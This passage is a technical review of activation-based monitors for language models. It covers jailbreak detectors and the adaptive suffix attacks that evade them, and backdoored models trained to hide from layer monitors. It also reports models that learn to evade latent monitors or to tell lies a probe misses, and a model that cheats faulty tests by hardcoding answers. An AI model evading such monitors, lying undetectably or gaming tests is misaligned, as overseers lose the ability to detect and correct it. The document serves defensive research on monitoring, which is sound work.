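A monitor can also limit an attacker by reading the activations at the request's own tokens, because text added after the request cannot change them. A monitor that reads activations at the end of the prompt lacks this protection.

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal*, looked for where refusal begins. They copied activations from a harmful prompt, such as one about making a bomb, into a matching prompt about making a cake, and checked whether the model refused the harmless request. Copying worked best just after the harmful word, in the middle layers. In a three-billion-parameter Llama model, copying there caused refusals more than 60% of the time, compared with about 30% at the last token.

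The SALO detector reads the raw activations of 11 middle layers at every token of the prompt. Small filters detect patterns across three neighbouring layers and two to five neighbouring tokens, and SALO keeps each filter's strongest response. The researchers trained it on about 5,500 prompts after removing those marked as jailbreaks.

They compared it with a fixed refusal direction at the last token and with a linear probe. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each detector caught, with a threshold that flags 10% of a set of harmless prompts, most of which sound harmful:

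| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B, plain requests | Llama 3.1 8B, suffix attacks | Qwen2.5 7B, plain requests | Qwen2.5 7B, suffix attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal direction, last token | 13.3% | 0.4% | 50.4% | 0.0% |
| Linear probe | 93.4% | 64.2% | 99.0% | 82.9% |
| SALO | 98.3% | 85.4% | 99.0% | 88.3% |

The fixed direction performed very poorly against suffix attacks, but the attacks explain only part of its failure, because on Llama it also missed most plain harmful requests. The linear probe is a fairer comparison for SALO, which beat it by 21 percentage points on Llama and 5 on Qwen.

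Most of SALO's strength seems to come from searching many positions for the strongest signal. When Hu and colleagues replaced its filters with ones that read a single layer and token at a time, detection of suffix attacks on Llama fell only from 85% to 80%. Averaging over positions instead of keeping the strongest response lowered it to 75%, and reduced detection of one family of natural-sounding jailbreaks from 100% to zero. Kramár and colleagues had a similar problem with averaging when a long prompt contained only a few harmful tokens.

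Hu and colleagues also tested SALO against an attacker with full access to it. On 70 requests to Qwen, the detection rate fell from 98.6% to 84.3%. But only one of the requests that escaped detection got a harmful answer, and it was a borderline request for a review of a product the writer had never used. In other cases, the attack text distorted the request so much that the model could no longer interpret it. For example, a request about manipulating financial markets led to a confused reply about a programming tool.

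The test is too small to establish the researchers' conclusion that an attacker cannot hide the refusal signal without destroying the harmful meaning. The attacker had only 50 search steps, while the informed attacks on Derya and Sunar's detector used more than 500 on average. The attack put heavy weight on evasion, which makes distorted requests more likely, and the researchers tried no lower weight. SALO also depends on the model recognising the harm. If a request is in a code that the model does not recognise as harmful, there may be no refusal signal to find.

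### Comparing neighbours at every layer

*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that starts from the full activation at the last token but keeps only one number per layer. The defender stores the activations of 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts. For a new prompt, the method sorts all 1,600 by their distance from it at each layer and records where the nearest harmless ones rank. A harmless prompt should have harmless neighbours at every layer, so these rank numbers stay low. A jailbreak tends to be close to harmful prompts at some layers and to harmless ones at others. An anomaly detector trained only on harmless prompts looks for unusual sequences of ranks across the layers.

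Zhang and colleagues compared this method with four earlier detectors and tailored an attack to each one. They set the thresholds to give a false-alarm rate of 5%. "Got through" is their estimate of how many attacks both produced a harmful answer and escaped detection.

| Detector | What it reads | Caught, Llama 2 | Got through, Llama 2 | Caught, Vicuna | Got through, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
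| HiddenDetect | A refusal vector at several layers, last token | 4% | 78% | 0% | 90% |
| SaP | Several boundaries at one layer | 0% | 62% | 0% | 92% |
| HSF | Full activations of the last few tokens at the last layer | 28% | 48% | 0% | 90% |
| GradSafe | Gradients | 12% | 50% | 0% | 81% |
| Manifold Trajectory Kinetics | Neighbour ranks at every layer, last token | 76% | 17% | 85% | 13% |

Against the four earlier detectors, an average of 60% of attacks on Llama 2 and 88% on Vicuna escaped detection and produced harm. The new method did much better, but the estimate of how many attacks succeeded against it may be slightly too low. Zhang and colleagues multiplied the share of attacks that produced harm by the share that escaped detection, which assumes that the two are independent. In Derya and Sunar's tests, every prompt that escaped detection also produced harm. If that were also true in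 Zhang and colleagues' tests, 24% of attacks on Llama 2 and 15% on Vicuna would have succeeded against the new method.

The attacks were also less direct because ranks change in jumps, so an attacker can't adjust a prompt smoothly to improve them and has to optimise a substitute goal. The researchers tried three substitutes, and the most successful setting got 19% through. A better substitute might get more through, so the results could partly reflect how hard the detector is to optimise against rather than a lack of prompts that would fool it.

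These experiments do give the conflict argument some support, because the attacker managed to evade detection more often mostly by giving up on the harmful answer. In the setting that reduced detection the most, to 29%, only 21% of the attacks still produced harmful answers.

### Is it the dimensions or the positions?

Two of the detectors that held up well use far fewer numbers than HSF, which caught no attacks on Vicuna. Representation Trajectory Verification uses 15 readings, and Manifold Trajectory Kinetics uses one per layer. HSF reads complete activations at several tokens, with thousands of entries each, so reading many dimensions at one layer was not enough to detect those attacks.

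But reading several layers isn't enough either, since HiddenDetect does so and failed almost completely. It combines the layers' scores into one total, which an attacker can lower without making the individual layers look normal. Suppose harmless requests score (0, 0, 0) on average at three layers, with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and harmful ones score (3, 3, 3). An attack that scores (−3, 0, 3) has a total of 0, the same as the average harmless request. But its Mahalanobis distance from the harmless average is √18 ≈ 4.2, and only 1% of harmless requests exceed 3.4, so a detector that compares the pattern across layers can catch it.

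Tests of backdoors provide the most direct comparison between monitoring one layer and monitoring many. In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, the attacker knew the detector and trained the model to hide the backdoor from it. With moderate pressure to hide, the version of the detector that read every layer caught all triggered inputs for three kinds of backdoor, while a one-layer version let 27.5% of attacks succeed for one kind. Under stronger pressure, attacks on the one-layer version succeeded 97% and 98.5% of the time for two of the backdoors and 35% of the time for the third. The attacker could change the model itself, so these results may not apply to attackers who can only write prompts.

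Derya and Sunar also varied the number of layers and tokens, but only against the attack designed for JBShield. Five tokens at layer 18 alone gave an AUROC of 0.992, almost the same as with three layers. One token at three layers gave 0.976, and going from 15 total readings to 25 made little difference. So against an attacker who ignores the detector, one well-chosen layer is nearly enough. This comparison doesn't show whether one layer would also withstand an attacker who knows about the detector.

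The position a probe reads can matter even without an attack. *Latent Undertow* (2026) found that combining several common typing errors lowered the detection rate of single-position probes by 12 percentage points at a 1% false-alarm rate. Reading at a position after the errors recovered 95% of the loss.

These results favour monitoring a few meaningful readings from several layers or tokens over monitoring thousands of dimensions from a single layer and token. But no study has yet tested the same informed attacker against monitors that differ only in the number of dimensions or only in the number of layers and tokens.

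Defenders can also keep part of the monitor secret. *Adaptively Robust LLM Monitoring via Activation Watermarking* (2026) proposes a monitor that depends on a secret key, so someone who knows the method still can't reproduce the exact monitor. The paper covers only attackers who can't query the real monitor, but a system that visibly blocks flagged requests would reveal something about the monitor with every reply.

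### When the model evades the monitor

A prompt writer can influence activations only through text, but training changes the model that computes them. McGuinness, Serrano and colleagues (2025) showed in *Neural Chameleons* that fine-tuning can train a model to evade monitors that were not used in its training. Reading several layers does not fully restore detection. According to *LLMs Learn to Evade Latent Monitors from Prior Feedback Alone* (2026), refitting the monitors to the changed model does not fully restore it either. In *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models*, Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues (2026) found that most of the 25 open models they tested could, when asked, partly control how a concept showed up in their activations, although none could confine the change to a chosen layer.

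Those researchers trained or instructed the models to change their activations. Developers could also encourage evasion by accident if they use a monitor to decide which behaviour to reward.

### Training with a lie detector

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested this with a linear probe that reads the last token at a middle layer. It is about as narrow as a monitor can be. In their setup, most of the people or models that label training data are cheap and prefer a convincing lie to the truth. The probe flags suspicious answers, and a more expensive labeller who prefers the truth checks them. The researchers simulated the labellers with fixed scores:

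| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Lie that the probe misses | 2 |
| Truthful answer | 1 |
| Lie that the probe flags | −1 |

The labels follow these scores with some randomness. They prefer a missed lie to a truthful answer 73% of the time, and a flagged lie to a truthful answer 12% of the time.

The best strategy under these scores is still to lie, provided that the probe misses the lie. If the model lied without regard to the probe, its average score would be

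2(1 − T) − T = 2 − 3T

where T is the true positive rate, the share of lies that the probe catches. That beats the truthful score of 1 only if T is below one third. A probe that catches 60% of lies should therefore be good enough to discourage indiscriminate lying.

A probe that missed many lies did not hold up in practice. Cundy and Gleave trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and learns from the ones that score best. When the probe caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies, the trained model lied more than 85% of the time. The model must have learned to favour lies that the probe missed. With a probe that caught 95% of lies, only 8% of the model's answers were lies.

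A high true positive rate helps because it leaves few missed lies in the training data. GRPO uses a reward model trained on the labels, and if that training data contains hardly any missed lies, the reward model doesn't learn to reward them.

Honesty also depended on how far training could move the model from its starting point, which developers limit with a penalty. At a true positive rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. The penalty mattered much less when the true positive rate was about 90%. Whether the model could experiment during training made a difference too. DPO, which learns from fixed pairs of answers, kept the rate of lying below 25% at realistic true positive rates.

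The evasion here was in the wording of the answers, because the probe always read the original model's activations, even when it scored text from the trained model. The trained model couldn't evade the probe by changing its own activations. It had to produce lies that the probe couldn't detect from the original model's activations.

One model was trained against a probe that caught 57% of lies. Training removed the part of the signal that led to punishment but left much of the rest. Most of the model's lies scored just low enough to pass, but many of these still scored well above truthful answers. A lower threshold would have caught them, but it would also have raised more false alarms.

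### Do larger models evade more?

Larger models might be better at finding a probe's weaknesses, but their activations might also make lies easier to detect. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, keeping each trained model about the same distance from its starting model. At a true positive rate of 99%, undetected lies fell from 34% of answers in the smallest model to 14% in the largest. The trend was reliable only at true positive rates of 80% or more.

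The undetected-lie rate can be 14% even though the probe catches 99% of lies in the training data, because nobody had selected those lies to pass the probe. The final check also used one fixed threshold for every model instead of the threshold from training.

The improvement came from larger models being more honest before reinforcement learning began, not from reward models being harder to exploit. At lower true positive rates, larger reward models were better at learning the cheap labellers' preference for undetected lies, but the larger models' initial honesty made up for this. In most of the experiments, the starting model's honesty and the reward model's preference affected the final rate of undetected lies about equally.

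A probe can catch most lies while flagging few truthful answers only if its training data resembles the text it monitors. Hollinsworth and colleagues report that, at a true positive rate of 90%, a probe trained on the same kind of conversation flagged 0.3% of truthful answers from Llama and 1.9% from Qwen. Probes trained on MASK, the benchmark of lies under pressure, flagged 3.7% for Llama and 43% to 67% for Qwen. A probe trained on text from other models also did badly on the model's own writing. At high true positive rates, it flagged more than half of the truthful answers from the eight-billion-parameter Llama.

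When the probe suits the data, the developer may not need the expensive labeller during this training. A version that skips the labeller and rejects every flagged answer, true or false, led to about as few undetected lies as the full version when the probe's true positive rate was high.

These results come from conversations in which the lie always contradicts something earlier in the text. Neither study tested models that reason at length before answering, or probes that read several layers. A wider monitor might keep a model honest at a lower true positive rate, or the model might just learn different lies that the monitor misses.

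Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a second monitor out of training to check whether the model has adapted to the first. The second monitor is useful only if it detects lies that the first one misses. A second linear probe trained on the same examples would probably give nearly the same scores, so a model that had learned to evade the first would probably evade the second too.

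## Can such a monitor serve as an alarm in a running system?

A monitor with a high AUROC can still fail as an alarm, as in the invented example in the first section. Gao found a real example with an AI agent running on Qwen2.5 7B. In the AgentDojo test, an attacker plants instructions in the results of the agent's tool calls. The monitors read the agent's activations after it received such a result and before it acted, and predicted whether it would carry out the attacker's instructions. Gao ran each case ten times because the agent's choices are partly random.

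One monitor, which averaged the activations over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.92 across individual runs. With a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which at least one run was unsafe, and with one meant to allow 10%, it caught four. It raised no false alarms at either setting, so both thresholds were stricter than necessary on the test cases.

Two other monitors instead raised too many false alarms. One read only the last token, and the other combined that reading with features of the text. At their 10% thresholds, they raised false alarms in 18.7% and 20.0% of cases and caught 20 and 22 of the 38 unsafe cases, respectively. A text-only monitor made the same decisions on the unsafe cases as the combined monitor and had the same false-alarm rate, so adding the activations neither improved detection nor reduced false alarms.

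The AUROC doesn't show either problem because it doesn't depend on a threshold. It was also calculated over single runs, whereas a false alarm on any safe run counted against the whole case. With only 38 unsafe cases (Gao had planned for at least 40), the first monitor's true detection rate could be as high as about 9%. Activation monitors did better on a set of high-stakes prompts in the same study, where adding activations to a text-based monitor raised detection from 38% to 64% at the 5% threshold.

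### How many safe cases a threshold needs

Suppose a designer scores m safe cases and puts the threshold at the highest score. The threshold is too low if more than 5% of future safe cases would exceed it. That happens only if all m cases came from the lower-scoring 95%, which has a probability of

0.95^m

For m = 59, this is 0.0485. A designer who wants 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is at most 5% therefore needs at least 59 safe cases. A 10% limit requires 29, and a 1% limit requires 299. These numbers don't measure how many unsafe cases the monitor will catch.

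The cases must also be independent, so ten runs of one task don't count as ten cases. In a second test, with an agent that used a website, Gao had only 23 independent safe cases for setting the threshold. The activation monitor's AUROC was 0.87, but Gao could not certify a threshold even at 10%, so the procedure left the alarm off.

Collecting enough cases doesn't help if they differ from the ones the monitor will see in use. For AgentDojo, Gao had 100 safe cases and set the 10% threshold at the fifth-highest score. The last-token monitor then raised 14 false alarms in 75 safe test cases. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the original 100, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.2%. False alarms can also be concentrated in one type of case, which an average rate doesn't show. At the 5% setting, the text-based monitor raised false alarms in 2.7% of safe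 cases overall but in 14% of those involving the chat program Slack.

### False alarms add up

An agent may take dozens of steps on one task, and a monitor may check each of them. If each check has a false-alarm rate of p and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% false alarm rate and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm on a task is 23% after five checks, 40% after ten and 64% after twenty. Real checks on the same task are rarely independent. With ten checks, the chance is still 5% if they all give false alarms on the same tasks, but rises to 50% if no two ever give a false alarm on the same task.

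The same formula applies when a system runs one monitor for each decision pair, such as complying and refusing, or honesty and deception. Ten independent monitors, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would together flag 9.6% of safe cases. If each monitor also checked ten steps of a task, the 100 checks would set off an alarm on 63% of safe tasks. To keep the total at 1% for ten monitors that check once, each would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.1%. Certifying a threshold at that rate takes about 3,000 independent safe cases, and the stricter threshold also catches fewer unsafe cases, as in the earlier example with eleven refusal directions.

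It's better to set the threshold for the whole set at once. The designer puts the monitors' scores on a common scale, records the highest score that any of them gives at any step of a safe task, and sets one threshold on these maxima. Then 299 independent safe tasks are enough for a limit of 1% per task, however many monitors there are and however much they overlap. This controls the false alarms, but each extra monitor can still push the threshold up and reduce what the others catch. (GAVEL's rules avoid some of this by requiring several signs together.)

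### Reading fewer directions saves almost no computation

Scoring one activation of 4,096 numbers along one direction takes 4,096 multiplications and about as many additions. Ten directions therefore take about 80,000 operations per token, compared with about 16 billion to run a language model with eight billion parameters, at about two operations per parameter.

| Monitor | Operations per token | Share of the model's own |
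|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the full activation | 8,000 | 0.00005% |
| Ten chosen directions | 80,000 | 0.0005% |
| Linear probe on all layers of a 46-layer model | 377,000 | 0.002% |
| Mahalanobis distance on the full activation | 34 million | 0.2% |

A linear probe on the full activation takes less computation than monitoring ten chosen directions, because the trained probe is a single direction. The Mahalanobis distance requires multiplying the activation by a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, but this adds only 0.2% to the model's computation. In Gao's measurements, copying out one layer's activations added no detectable delay when the model handled one request at a time, and 0.067% when it handled eight.

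Monitoring only a few directions saves storage. At two bytes per number, the full activations for a million tokens at one layer take about 8 gigabytes, while ten scores per token take 20 megabytes. This helps if an operator wants to keep a record for later review, and a few named scores are also easier for a person to review. It also helps with training on very long prompts. Kramár and colleagues found that training a probe on prompts of up to a million tokens cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, because the activations didn't fit in their processors' memory. Keeping only a few scores per token would presumably avoid most of that cost, but the designer would have to choose the directions before seeing how they behave in long prompts.

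### Passing suspicious cases to a stronger classifier

Most of the probes that AI companies have described in deployed or near-deployed systems do a first check and pass suspicious cases to a language model, mainly to keep costs down. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes an earlier defence against jailbreaks, separate classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

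Anthropic's newer system, which Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, looks for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 is writing its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier made from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange as well, and the system combines the two scores:

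z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges for a second check, and the full system flagged 0.05%. That would be about 55,000 second checks and 500 refusals per million exchanges.

The second check lets the probe use a much looser threshold. Suppose unsafe exchanges score three standard deviations above safe ones on average, and both follow bell curves of equal width. Used alone and limited to flagging 0.05% of safe exchanges, the probe would catch 39% of unsafe ones. With a 5.5% limit, it would catch 92%. But it couldn't block every exchange it flagged, because if one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, there would be about 550 false alarms for each harmful exchange.

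The system added 3.5% as much computation as Cunningham and colleagues' version of the earlier system. The second classifier accounts for nearly all of that 3.5%, so a probe that used less computation would barely reduce the total. The improvement in refusals is smaller than a comparison of 0.05% with 0.38% suggests, because the earlier design refused 0.073% of production traffic. A version with two language-model classifiers and no probe refused 0.036%.

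Paid testers made about 198,000 attempts to attack the system and found one serious weakness. None found a method that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found about four serious weaknesses, so the result is encouraging, but the difference could be luck.

The probe and the second classifier together also did much better on recorded jailbreaks than either alone. Their scores were less correlated than those of two language-model classifiers, so the probe seems to detect something that the classifiers miss. On its own, though, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

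Google DeepMind's design sets two thresholds on the probe's score. The system lets a request through if it scores below the lower threshold and flags it if it scores above the upper one. A language model decides only the cases in between. Kramár and colleagues found that passing 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave fewer errors than using either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. Their measure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. A combination that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash also did slightly better than Flash.

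Neither Anthropic nor Google selects a subspace first. Anthropic's probe gives a weight to every entry of every layer, and attacks succeeded more often when Cunningham and colleagues used fewer layers. Google's probes read every entry of one middle layer and pass it through a small neural network. Neither paper compares its probes with probes limited to a preselected subspace, so we don't know whether the limited probes would have done worse.

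A two-stage system also misses any attack that its first-stage probe scores too low to pass on to the stronger classifier. Google's selected probe missed 42% of cyberattack requests that a language model had rewritten as stories, while Flash missed 21% when run on all of them. A narrow first stage would therefore need testing on the kinds of misuse that the second stage is supposed to catch.

### The Assistant Axis

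A monitor can also correct the model directly instead of alerting anyone. The Assistant Axis, which Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) introduced in *The Assistant Axis*, works this way with a single direction. The researchers told three open models to play 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester and a ghost. Each model answered 240 questions in each role under five different instructions. A language model checked which answers really were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations of those answers to get one vector per role. They did the same for the model's ordinary answers. The axis is the difference

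v = (average for the ordinary assistant) − (average over the roles)

This is a difference of means between "assistant" and "some other character". It was close to the top principal component of the role vectors, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. Lu and colleagues still recommend the difference of means, because the top component might represent something else in another model.

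In simulated conversations, the score along the axis stayed high when the user wanted help with code or writing, but fell when the user talked about emotional problems or pressed the model about its own consciousness. When the researchers gave a model a role and then asked harmful questions, lower scores went with more harmful answers, but the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52 in magnitude). For example, the angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. An alarm based on this score would therefore go off during a lot of harmless role-play.

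Lu and colleagues avoid some of that cost by adjusting the activation instead of blocking the reply. They call this activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the score and τ is the lowest allowed score. If the score is above τ, the minimum is zero and nothing changes. Otherwise the formula adds just enough of v to bring the score up to τ, leaving the part of h at right angles to v unchanged. For example, the activation (3, 1, 2) and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the first section give a score of 2.6. If τ is 2, the activation stays as it is. If τ is 4, the formula adds 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8, 0), giving (3.84, 2.12, 2), which scores exactly 4.

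The researchers applied this formula at every token, in 8 of the 64 layers of Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 layers of Llama 3.3 70B. They set τ at the 25th percentile of the scores in their collection of answers, close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. If the scores for ordinary answers are roughly symmetric around their average, the formula slightly changes about half of the model's ordinary behaviour, so it acts more often than an emergency brake would.

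Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on jailbreaks that assign the model a persona, while Anthropic's summary gives roughly 50%. These jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time without capping, so a 60% reduction would still leave about a quarter to a third of them working. Scores stayed about the same on four benchmarks, which tested instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the value of τ using these same tests, so the results may somewhat overstate how well capping works.

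The evidence on drift in ordinary conversations is a few replayed examples. In one, a simulated user in distress grew attached to Llama and hinted at suicide, and the model encouraged the idea. With capping and the same user messages, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. Nobody has measured how often capping prevents such drift across many conversations. The benchmarks may also have missed some damage. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) examined a simpler method that adds the same vector every time, and found that steering could harm abilities its benchmarks didn't cover, even when losses on those benchmarks stayed within set limits.

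Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, used capping on a direction that separates the decision to cheat from the decision not to. They gave Qwen3.5 27B programming tasks with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating, for instance by writing the expected answers into the code. They computed one direction for passages in which the model cheats and another for passages in which it declines to. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, perhaps because both kinds of passage come when the model is about to finish. They then subtracted the second direction from the first, which removes what the two share.

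Without intervention, the model cheated on 27% of these tasks. Capping reduced this to 3% or less without significantly changing how many ordinary tasks the model solved. Giving the model written principles against cheating reduced it to 2%, but Meek and colleagues expect such instructions to become less effective in long sessions.

Unlike an alarm, capping works only along a direction that has a causal effect on the behaviour.

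### When the model or the task changes

Companies often update a model after training a monitor on it. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. The probes were trained on two open models, one with two billion parameters and one with seven billion. Duan then changed the models in twelve ways and tested the old probes on the new activations.

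Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of the combinations of model, probe and layer. Fine-tuning lowered it by that much for 43% to 54% of the probes, depending on the method, and left about one in seven with an AUROC below 0.70.

The effect of updates also depended on the probe's task. Across all updates, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 for 57% of the personal-information probes but only 8% of the refusal probes. Duan suggests that personal information may lie along directions in which activations vary little, and that fine-tuning shifts those directions more easily. If so, a monitor restricted to the top principal components, where activations vary most, might stay accurate for longer, but Duan tested only probes on full activations.

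An alarm's detection rate can fall substantially even when AUROC barely changes. For the high-stakes probes, median AUROC fell by only 0.014, but the median detection rate at a false alarm rate of 1% fell by 12 percentage points.

Fine-tuning mostly moved the information instead of destroying it. New probes trained on the updated model recovered 98% of the lost performance in the median case. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. The operator runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix A that turns new activations into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then scores a new activation x′ as

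wᵀ(Ax′) + b

In a smaller test, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. But a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUROC or got above 0.70, which is a low bar for an alarm. The operator would still have to score new safe cases and set the threshold again.

A change of task can require a new threshold even when the model and direction stay the same. When Meek and colleagues moved their directions from programming to questions in ordinary language, the scores were distributed differently. They set aside 91 of their 400 examples to choose new thresholds. With these thresholds, capping with the old directions also reduced cheating on the questions. A new threshold is enough only if the direction still separates the two decisions. If it doesn't, as in many of the transfer tests described earlier, the designer needs new examples of both decisions.
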